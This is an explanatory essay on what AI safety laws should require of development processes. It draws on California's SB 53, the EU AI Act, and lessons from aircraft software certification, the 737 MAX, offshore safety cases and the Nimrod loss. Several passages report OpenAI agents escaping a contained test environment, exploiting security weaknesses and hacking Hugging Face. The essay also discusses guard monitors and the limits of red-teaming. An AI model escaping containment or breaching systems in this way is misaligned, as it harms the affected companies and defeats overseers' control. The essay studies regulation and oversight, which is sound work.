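# What AI safety laws should require of the way AI systems are developed

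## Rules about how AI is developed, and what to look for in them

An AI safety law is a statute or regulation meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most such laws are recent. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and enacted almost 150 of them. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the US think tank AEI.

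Some provisions in these laws set the results a system must achieve. Others govern how developers look for hazards, what they test and document, how they handle changes, and how they monitor the system after release. Provisions about the developer's process matter most where nobody can state the right result in advance, which is true of much of AI.

### Non-compliance and failure

Non-compliance means that a developer does not do what the law requires, and failure means that a system causes harm or behaves dangerously. Either can happen without the other. In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provided a disputed example of non-compliance and a clear example of failure, both involving California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

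SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including "loss of control", meaning AI systems that slip out of human control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier in any category. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it is "confident" it complies. OpenAI did publish evaluations under a different internal document, but the Midas Project says that document has no assessment for loss of control. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did not comply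 with the law, whether or not the models are safe.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said that this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI may still have broken the law. In November, the state sued the company over cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

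A law needs to enforce its rules with audits and fines, and also to punish harm. If it only enforces rules, developers may obey every one and still release dangerous systems, because the rules didn't cover the danger. If it only punishes harm, the penalties come late and may not deter developers. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, explain why penalties may not deter firms in the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* of their 2018 study of safety rules for dangerous industries. They give three reasons: firms may not believe an accident will happen to them, bankruptcy and insurance limit what they would pay, and misconduct can be worth more than the penalty. Where the harm could be catastrophic, penalties afterwards are not acceptable as the only control.

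The two problems also make each other worse. A regulator mostly learns which dangers its rules miss by hearing about incidents. If the reporting threshold is too high to cover a hack by escaped AI agents, the regulator loses its best chance to learn that the rules need fixing.

### Three kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule specifies exactly what a developer must do. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline whenever a user asks for instructions for self-harm. A performance standard specifies a result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, a car's AI-assisted brakes must pass the same test as any other brakes. Both examples come from *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), the best-known argument for a third kind of rule, the process requirement.

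A process requirement is a duty to plan, test, document and review in a set way. For example, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. The article does not list the risks, so providers must identify the foreseeable ones themselves, evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and keep looking for new risks once the system is on the market.

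Coglianese, a legal scholar, and Crum, a computer scientist, sort these rules using a scheme from the National Academies' study. The scheme classifies a rule by whether it requires an action (means) or a result (ends), and by whether it targets one contributor to the harm (micro) or the harm as a whole (macro).

| | Means: the rule commands an action | Ends: the rule commands a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
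| Micro: one contributor to the harm | Prescriptive rule. The chatbot must show a crisis hotline. | Performance standard. The AI-assisted brakes must pass the braking test. |
| Macro: the harm as a whole | Process requirement. The developer must run a risk management system and keep it current. | General duty or liability. The developer pays if its system causes serious harm. |

Process requirements let the developer pick its own safety measures, so people often call them "flexible". The National Academies point out that they are also prescriptive in the ordinary meaning of the word, because they tell a firm how to manage itself and don't let it do something else instead. For example, a developer under Article 9 can decide that a risk needs no new safeguard, but it still has to analyze the risk.

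Each type of rule trades off how easily it can be checked against how directly it addresses the harm. An inspector can see in a minute whether the hotline appears, but its presence doesn't show that suicides are being prevented. A performance standard addresses the harm more directly but needs a measurement the regulator can trust. Process requirements are useful where nobody has such a measurement.

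### Why fixed rules fit AI badly

Coglianese and Crum base their argument on how regulators generalise. To set a design standard or a safety test, a regulator assumes a fairly stable class of products that cause a known set of problems for reasons people understand reasonably well. A guardrail on a mountain road similarly works because the road stays where it is.

They argue that AI meets none of these conditions. The products have little in common: a skin-cancer detector, a film recommender and a large language model differ in purpose, internal structure and training data. The harms vary as much. Their examples include a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018, a teenager's suicide after social media algorithms had shown her material on self-harm, and photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. AI systems also keep changing, because developers reconfigure their models and new data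 can change how a model performs. General-purpose models make this worse because a single model performs many functions for its users. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) discusses that problem at length.

A weakness of prescriptive rules is that the regulator has to know the right action beforehand. For example, a regulator might ban the use of race as an input to prevent discrimination, but a model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes, and the ban may also stop a developer from finding and correcting the bias.

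Performance standards are hard to write because the law has to define the result it requires. For safety, that means deciding how safe is safe enough, a question Coglianese raised in an earlier essay for The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Fairness is no easier to define. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of it, many of them mutually exclusive. A law that only says "the system must be fair" leaves the developer to pick one.

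The claim is narrower than the slogan about leashes and guardrails suggests. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, such as the braking test for brakes. They also accept prescriptive rules where both the risk and the remedy are obvious, as with the hotline. The process requirement is meant to catch risks that no one listed in advance. In the Arizona crash, an experimental self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact without ever determining whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum speculate that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night, which illustrates how the process requirement is supposed to work.

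*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should target applications and their effects, and be wary of rules for the model itself, because the many uses of a general-purpose model share no single regulatory goal. This is persuasive for harms that depend on the use, such as a biased hiring decision, but much less so for the OpenAI models that escaped from a testing environment, where there was no application to regulate.

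The argument from variety also has a gap. It shows that one fixed rule cannot cover all AI, but not how well separate fixed rules for brakes, chatbots and hiring tools would work if a regulator revised them often.

### What goes wrong with process requirements

Rules about how AI is developed are often vague. If a law requires developers to manage risk "appropriately", they have little idea what will satisfy the regulator, and the regulator has little to enforce. Coglianese and Crum leave the regulator to decide how demanding the required measures should be and how precisely the rule should describe them.

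Another danger is that firms can "go through the motions", producing plans and analyses that formally comply with the rule without making the product any safer. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese warns that firms may take their duties seriously at first but let them decay into routine form-filling over the years.

To judge whether a firm's plan is any good, a regulator needs people who understand that firm's technology. The National Academies list the lack of such people among the main drawbacks of this type of rule. Firms can lack them too, and a small developer may have to hire staff just to do the required analysis.

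Coglianese and Crum concede most of this. In response, they propose audits by the regulator or third parties, with a legal right for auditors to see how the developer trained and runs the system. They would also tighten the duties on systems with a bad record, through more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or a requirement that the regulator approve the firm's plan. They point to falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness after similar rules in other fields. Targeted rules can help as well, and the National Academies found that regulators of dangerous industries tend to combine them with management rules.

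Audits address the problem of empty paperwork better than the problem of weak regulators. They can expose a plan that exists only on paper, but competent people have to conduct them or check the auditors' work. Relying on audits therefore makes regulators' expertise more important. A legislature that adopts process requirements without paying for expert staff will probably get only paperwork.

### Principles first, rules later

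How specific a duty should be is a separate question from whether it should regulate means or ends, since a process requirement can be loose ("manage the risks of your model") or exact ("run this test before each release and keep the results"). For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats specificity as a scale and sets it separately for each requirement. The scale runs from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that names the evaluation protocol.

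They advise starting mostly with broad principles and close supervision. Developers would have a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would get investigative powers and perhaps a permanent presence in developers' offices. They might also require a safety case before deployment, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Outside parties would test the models and audit whether companies follow their own policies. Governments would urgently build up expertise. As good practice emerges, the principles would become more specific rules. A few duties could be specific from the start, such as which categories of information developers must report.

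Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators do not always move from principles towards rules. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after it had become clear that the requirements were burdensome and did not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

The proposal depends on seven explicit assumptions. Two are that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. Three are that developers are best placed to invent better practices, that their incentives nevertheless diverge from the public interest, and that they can cope with legal uncertainty. The last two are that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but that judging a company's practices is easier than writing detailed rules for them. According to the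 proposal, a more rule-heavy approach may be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

By late 2026 two of the assumptions look weaker, though only for certain duties. Poor understanding of the risks is a weaker reason for vague duties now that models have escaped from a test environment. A legislature doesn't need a full theory of AI risk to require a report of every such escape, whatever the damage. Immature safety practices are also a weaker reason for vague duties to publish and report. Three states have legislated on safety frameworks and incident reports, and OpenAI's own framework already has numbered tiers. A rule that no model may be sold without its published tiers would not require more than the science supports. This doesn't show that tests for dangerous capabilities are mature enough for a law to prescribe one.

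The assumption about incentives has held up better, and it will look stronger if California proves its allegations. But it gives little guidance, because, as Schuett and colleagues admit, companies with the wrong incentives may interpret principles in their own favour and may equally well game precise rules.

SB 53 has hardly tested the idea that regulators can judge rules they couldn't write. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that companies choose their own rules and the law only makes them follow through. On that description, California adopted the flexible part of the proposal without the close supervision meant to go with it. One year of one state's law is limited evidence, and it counts against California's version more than against the idea.

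The assumption that companies can cope with uncertainty applies only to the largest ones. Schuett and colleagues had in mind a few developers worth billions, and they recommend lighter regulation for most AI systems. A small firm that makes hiring software needs a clear rule more than those developers do.

### Who fills in the detail

Somebody has to turn "acceptable level of risk" into something an engineer can act on. Schuett and colleagues assess legislatures, regulators and standards bodies for this role by asking what each knows, how fast it can revise its text, whether its interests match the public's, and whether anyone above it can keep it in check. They argue that for now developers should write their own detailed safety policies under supervision. The same questions apply to a code of practice, in which a group of invited authors spells out what a statute requires.

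| Who writes the detail | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Usually the slowest to amend its text | Little of its own | Answers to voters, but companies lobby it |
| Regulator | Varies by country | Limited now, and can grow with funding | Good, unless industry captures it |
| Standards body | Often slow, because many parties must agree | Strong on general engineering, short of inside knowledge of frontier models | Poor where industry members dominate |
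| Authors of a code | Can be quick, if they need no full consensus | Depends on who gets an invitation | Depends on how much say the companies have |
| Developer | The fastest | The best, with full access to its own models | The least |

The people who know a frontier model best work for the company that wants to sell it, so those with the most expertise are usually not independent. As a partial solution, Schuett and colleagues suggest that a regulator can let a standards body draft the detailed rules but keep the power to decide whether following them counts as obeying the law. If the regulator gives up that power, the standards body in practice decides what the law requires.

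### Eight provisions to look for

Eight provisions address the problems above. Hazard analysis, evidence before release, control of changes, and monitoring mainly guard against failure, while outside checking, named responsibility, and sanctions mainly guard against non-compliance. Coverage provisions define who has these duties.

1. Who is covered. The law has to say which developers and which systems fall under it. Coglianese and Crum offer a rough test: would a human who did the same task need regulating, and what is the worst that the AI could do? Turning that into a threshold is harder.

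2. Hazard analysis. The developer must work out in writing how its system could cause harm, including through misuse that it can foresee. Every later duty depends on this one, because nobody tests for a hazard they haven't thought of.

3. Evidence before release. This may be a set of test results or a full safety case. The point to check is who decides how much evidence is enough. If the developer decides alone, the duty can shrink to publishing whatever it has.

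4. Outside checking. A regulator or an independent verifier examines the developer's work, with access to documents, data and the model itself. It matters who chooses and pays the verifier.

5. Control of changes. Developers keep altering their models after release, and evidence about last month's version may not hold for this month's. The law should say which changes call for a new assessment. A White House memorandum under President Biden, for instance, told federal agencies to test the AI they use at least once a year and after every significant modification.

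6. Monitoring and incident reports. The developer watches the system in use and tells the regulator, within a deadline, when it has caused serious harm or nearly has. The Hugging Face episode shows how much depends on the threshold. Coglianese and Crum also recommend channels like the US aviation regulator's anonymous system, through which anyone can report dangerous behaviour by pilots.

7. Named responsibility, with protection for staff who speak up. One identifiable person answers for the safety work, so that a lapse has an owner. Employees often see a problem long before an auditor could, and they are more likely to report it if the company can't punish them for it.

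8. Sanctions, including the power to stop a release. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, as Nolan and Forlini report, which is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Even a large fine arrives after the model is out. Where the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, the regulator needs the power to block a release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

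## Aircraft software: more evidence where failure would be worse

Aviation regulators have long had to decide whether to trust software that nobody can test completely. They require developers to follow a process that is stricter the more harm a fault could do. The main standard is DO-178C, which RTCA, a US standards body, published in 2011 to replace a 1992 version. Aviation authorities around the world use it, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).

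The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on safety assessment, *AC 25.1309-1B*, says that engineers can find mistakes in a simple system by testing everything it can do, but that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or take too many tests. The target rate for the worst failures, about one per billion flight hours, is also too low to measure, since a single aircraft would have to fly for some 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Regulators therefore look at how the developer built and checked the software.

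### From severity to evidence

The developer first lists the ways an aircraft function could fail and classifies the effect of each, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The software's level, from E up to A, depends on the worst effect it could contribute to. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet. One objective, for example, is to establish that the detailed design complies with the requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author of the work must do the checking, though that person may be a colleague at the same company.

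| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Objectives | Checked independently | Test coverage of the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 | Each condition changes the result on its own |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | About 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 | Each decision comes out both ways |
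| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 | Each statement runs |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 | None |

The probabilities come from the FAA's guidance and cover failure of the aircraft function from any cause, not just software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the numbers of objectives. Other published counts of objectives are three lower at each level from A to D. The figures for independent checks come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools.

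The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. At Level D, the source code isn't part of the design data that the regulator approves. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but the number that need an independent check rises by twelve, and the testing is harder.

### Tracing a requirement into code

DO-178C also requires traceability, a documented link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. *DesCert* (2022), a research project on evidence for certification, follows these links from system requirements through high-level and low-level requirements to code and tests.

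A simplified example is the thrust reverser, which directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If it opens in flight, the aircraft can crash, as Lauda Air Flight 004 did. The chain might look like this:

- System requirement: the reverser must not open in flight.
- High-level requirement: the software opens the reverser only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the aircraft is on the ground.
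- Low-level requirement: the aircraft counts as on the ground if there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning.
- Code: open = lever AND (weight OR spinning).
- Test: pull the lever with no weight on the wheels and the wheels still. The reverser must stay shut.

An engineer can follow the links forwards to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or backwards to find code that nobody asked for.

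Level A demands "modified condition/decision coverage". The tests must show that each condition can change the result while the other conditions stay the same. The code above has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reverser should open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
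| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the lever, tests 1 and 3 the weight, and tests 3 and 4 the wheels. A decision with ten conditions would need at least eleven tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

Suppose a programmer reverses the wheel check by mistake, so that still wheels count as a sign of being on the ground. The software passes tests 1 and 2, which would satisfy the coverage rule for Level B because the decision has come out both ways. In test 3, which represents an aircraft in flight whose pilot has pulled the lever, the faulty code opens the reverser and the tester finds the mistake. A Level B developer might find it too, since every requirement needs tests, but the coverage rule would not guarantee that.

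The requirement in the example is also wrong, and even full coverage would not reveal this. Wheels keep spinning for a while after take-off, so test 4 could describe an aircraft that has just left the ground. The software would open the reverser and still pass the test, because that is what the requirement tells it to do.

### A short rule and an accepted standard

The binding US rule is very short. As revised by FAA (2024), it requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure, a hazardous failure to be "extremely remote", and a major failure to be "remote". The regulation defines these terms in words. For instance, "extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure during the operational life of all aircraft of that type.

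The numbers and the software standard are in guidance. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, "but not the only means". A company can propose another method, but if it chooses the FAA's, it must follow that method in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) nearly identical guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the particular product.

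This technique lets engineers update the standard without a change in the law, while the regulator keeps the power to decide whether following the standard is enough. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators keep this power as a safeguard when a standards body writes the details. The technique also allows new methods, but puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to use one.

One drawback of DO-178C is that it isn't freely available. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* reports that its authors had to join RTCA to read it. Large aircraft manufacturers can easily afford membership, but an AI law that covers small developers would be harder to defend if they had to pay to find out what it requires of them.

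Under the guidance, a developer that modifies approved software must also analyse what the change affects and repeat the checks that the analysis shows are needed. Before reusing old software, the developer must correct known flaws in the process that produced it. The FAA can ask for any of the underlying records.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, a software function that pushed the nose down when the sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crews lost control.

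Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. According to the US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

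The classification mattered because the rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had classified an MCAS failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. The FAA notes that this principle dropped out of the general safety rule by accident in 1970, although manufacturers still followed it and a separate rule stated it for flight controls. The 2024 revision restored it to the general rule.

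The FAA also delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. For the MAX, Boeing staff reviewed the safety assessment that covered MCAS. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so it could move the tail surface about four times as far as first planned. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. In results the House committee published from a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

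Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. The House committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the rules were flawed. By that account, the MAX failed despite following the rules, although the US Justice Department later charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA because two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS.

More work on the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, since MCAS did what its specification required. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the accidents to missing or mistaken safety requirements, and call MCAS a typical but "egregious" case. They give no figures, but their claim fits what investigators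 found about the MAX.

When more severe hazards bring more duties, a company can save the most work by classifying a hazard as less severe than it is. It can then follow the rules for every later check. An AI law that copies this structure needs someone outside the company to check the classification and the assumptions about human behaviour behind it.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must now review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a safety assessment. It also approves each employee who will act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with that employee's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. The Act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers'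 employees and required large manufacturers to run safety management systems. The FAA issued its revised guidance on safety assessment partly to implement the Act.

### Why tracing breaks down for neural networks

DO-178C assumes that people can write down what software should do in steps small enough to turn into code. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from an algorithm that adjusts a very large number of values until the network's outputs fit the training examples. No particular value implements a requirement such as "recognise a runway sign in rain", so an engineer can't point to the part that meets the requirement, or find a part that does something nobody asked for.

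Test coverage is also much weaker evidence for a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and testing it on a single image may run nearly all of that code. Full coverage is then no evidence of how the network will handle the next image.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) checks a network that reads runway signs against the existing standard's objectives for Level C. It treats the trained network itself as the detailed design, then uses tests to show that this design meets the requirements. This can satisfy the objectives, but a test result replaces a link between requirements and design that an engineer could once follow and question. The method would be harder to defend at Level A, where much more depends on knowing why the software behaves as it does.

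In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that the old method is limited, because requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, which cannot be separated from the training data. It wants evidence of how developers collected, selected and labelled the data, and of whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Inspectors can trace this evidence, but good data do not guarantee that the network learned the right thing.

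### What carries over to AI

Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers (1) describe the environment, (2) state what the system must do, (3) analyse the hazards, (4) set safety requirements and (5) check that those requirements deal with every hazard. They then (6) specify how the system will work, (7) verify that it meets the requirements and (8) assemble the whole argument in an assurance case, a broader form of safety case.

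Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. General-purpose models add a problem with steps 1 to 5, since their developers don't know where customers will use them. Aviation avoids that problem because the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a particular aircraft.

Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless think most of the approach is useful for AI. They consider hazard analysis, the check on safety requirements and the assurance case the most important steps and the most likely to go wrong. For general-purpose models, they suggest working through all the steps for a set of representative applications, including both ordinary uses and the worst imaginable ones, because a small risk may become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it. Lawmakers could require this without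 knowing how the model works inside.

They also recommend a "guard", a simpler and thoroughly checked component that monitors the AI and intervenes when it leaves safe limits. Nuclear plants similarly monitor pressure, temperature and flow instead of modelling everything in the reactor core. None of the company or national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024 mentioned such designs. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

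A guard works best where checking an output is easier than producing it. It suits a braking system, because a separate device can measure speed and distance. It is less promising for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a guard that could recognise every harmful answer might need to be about as capable as the chatbot, and might be as hard to verify.

Aviation's precise reliability targets carry over to AI less well than the rest of its approach. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, give "very low confidence", and that developers cannot reach the reliability of critical systems just by trying harder with everyday methods. If they are right, a law that demanded a one-in-a-billion failure rate from a language model would lead to numbers that nobody could support. A law could still require more evidence and more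 independent checking for more dangerous uses.

### Where Europe's aviation rules for AI stand

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, adapted to aviation. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of 10 September 2026.

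EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people, as well as by severity. At Level 0, AI processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA wants the amount of evidence to reflect both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. For example, a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it would need approval if people trusted it without that check.

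EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It expects developers to show that the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Boeing's assumption about pilots failed that test. The first proposal covers only systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's only publication on Level 3 so far is a draft concept paper from June 2026.

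## Oil platforms and factories: safety plans and the people who check them

The FAA tells software developers which objectives to meet, while Britain's offshore oil regulator leaves more to the company. Each operator must write a safety case for its platform and may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. Makers of self-driving vehicles already write safety cases, and some AI researchers want developers of frontier models to do the same. Britain began requiring safety cases offshore after one disaster, and another disaster showed how badly they can go wrong.

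### Piper Alpha and the duty to make a case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the pipe with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening the other pump failed. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the first pump. Gas leaked out around the plate and exploded. The fire pumps did not start automatically, because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil, which fed the fire, and then the gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke in the accommodation block while they waited for instructions.

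Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The night shift should have learned about the valve from Piper Alpha's permit system, but staff had stopped following it properly and managers had not noticed. Government inspectors had visited shortly before the disaster and missed the problem too. Another rule about valves would have done little to prevent these lapses. Cullen instead recommended that every operator systematically examine its own installation and defend the result to a regulator. The government also moved offshore safety from the energy department, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

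Regulations of 1992, which the government has since revised twice, put the safety case into law. The operator must show that:

- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks and taken, or will take, measures to make them as low as reasonably practicable;
- its management system is good enough to keep the installation within health and safety law;
- it has arrangements for auditing that system.

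Cullen also wanted operators to show by calculation that people could survive in a refuge on the platform for long enough to escape.

HSE accepts a safety case when it is satisfied with the operator's argument, but it doesn't certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible if something goes wrong. Once the case is accepted, the operator is legally required to follow the procedures in it, so inspectors can visit the platform and check whether people do. The operator must also consult the workers' safety representatives, review the case at least every five years, and have HSE accept a revised case for any major change. California's SB 53, by contrast, doesn't require a developer to get anyone's approval for the safety framework it publishes.

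### As low as reasonably practicable

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British workplace law. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a stronger fire wall would halve the yearly chance of a fire that kills ten people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years the wall would save a tenth of a life on average. If a life is valued at £2 million, that benefit is worth £200,000. A wall that costs £400,000 fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably have to build it, because a cost of twice the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. If the wall cost £20 million, the operator could refuse. The law sets no exact ratio,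 so operators and inspectors argue about the cases in between.

A very large risk can count as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) if no affordable measure would reduce it. HSE therefore also sets an upper limit, and normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. An AI law that only requires "reasonable" safeguards has no such limit, so a developer could release a dangerous model on the grounds that nobody knows how to make it safer.

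The calculation also needs an estimate of how much each measure reduces the risk. Offshore engineers can base this estimate on records of leaks, fires and equipment failures. AI developers have very few such records for severe harms, so their ALARP arguments would depend much more on judgement.

### Did accidents fall?

Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since 1988, and reported oil and gas leaks have fallen well below the levels of the early 1990s. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that safety cases in particular made platforms safer.

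Disasters of this size are too rare for their number to show whether the new rules worked. Piper Alpha, in 1988, was the only one in the roughly 21 years after British offshore gas production began in 1967. If such disasters struck at random once every 21 years on average, there would be about a one in six chance of none in the next 38 years, even if nothing had changed after 1988. Leaks are common enough to count, but it is hard to separate the effect of safety plans on them from that of other changes. Britain also introduced a new regulator, elected safety representatives and emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, and North Sea production later declined. No group of British platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison.

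Accepted safety cases also did not guarantee good maintenance. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found safety-critical equipment in poor condition on many of them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the main proposal to bring the method to AI, concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, but points out that practitioners mostly consider them effective. That is some evidence, although practitioners who have spent years writing safety cases are not neutral judges. *Safety Cases* breaks the question into smaller ones: what needs a safety case is supposed to meet, how it meets them, and what those steps look like when the work is going badly. Safety case work that is going badly is easier to study than rare disasters, and Britain has one very thorough account of it.

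### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft dating from the 1960s, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The pipe and the refuelling system had been badly designed, and the flaws had been in the aircraft for years.

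The Nimrod had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

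In the executive summary, reposted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames all three organisations. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but gave the impression at the handover meetings that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave traces these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

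On paper, the company that wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, the customer and an independent adviser all checked the same hazards. Each approval made it easier for the next party to approve. An AI law that requires a second and third reviewer may improve safety very little unless each reviewer has to state what they examined and what they concluded.

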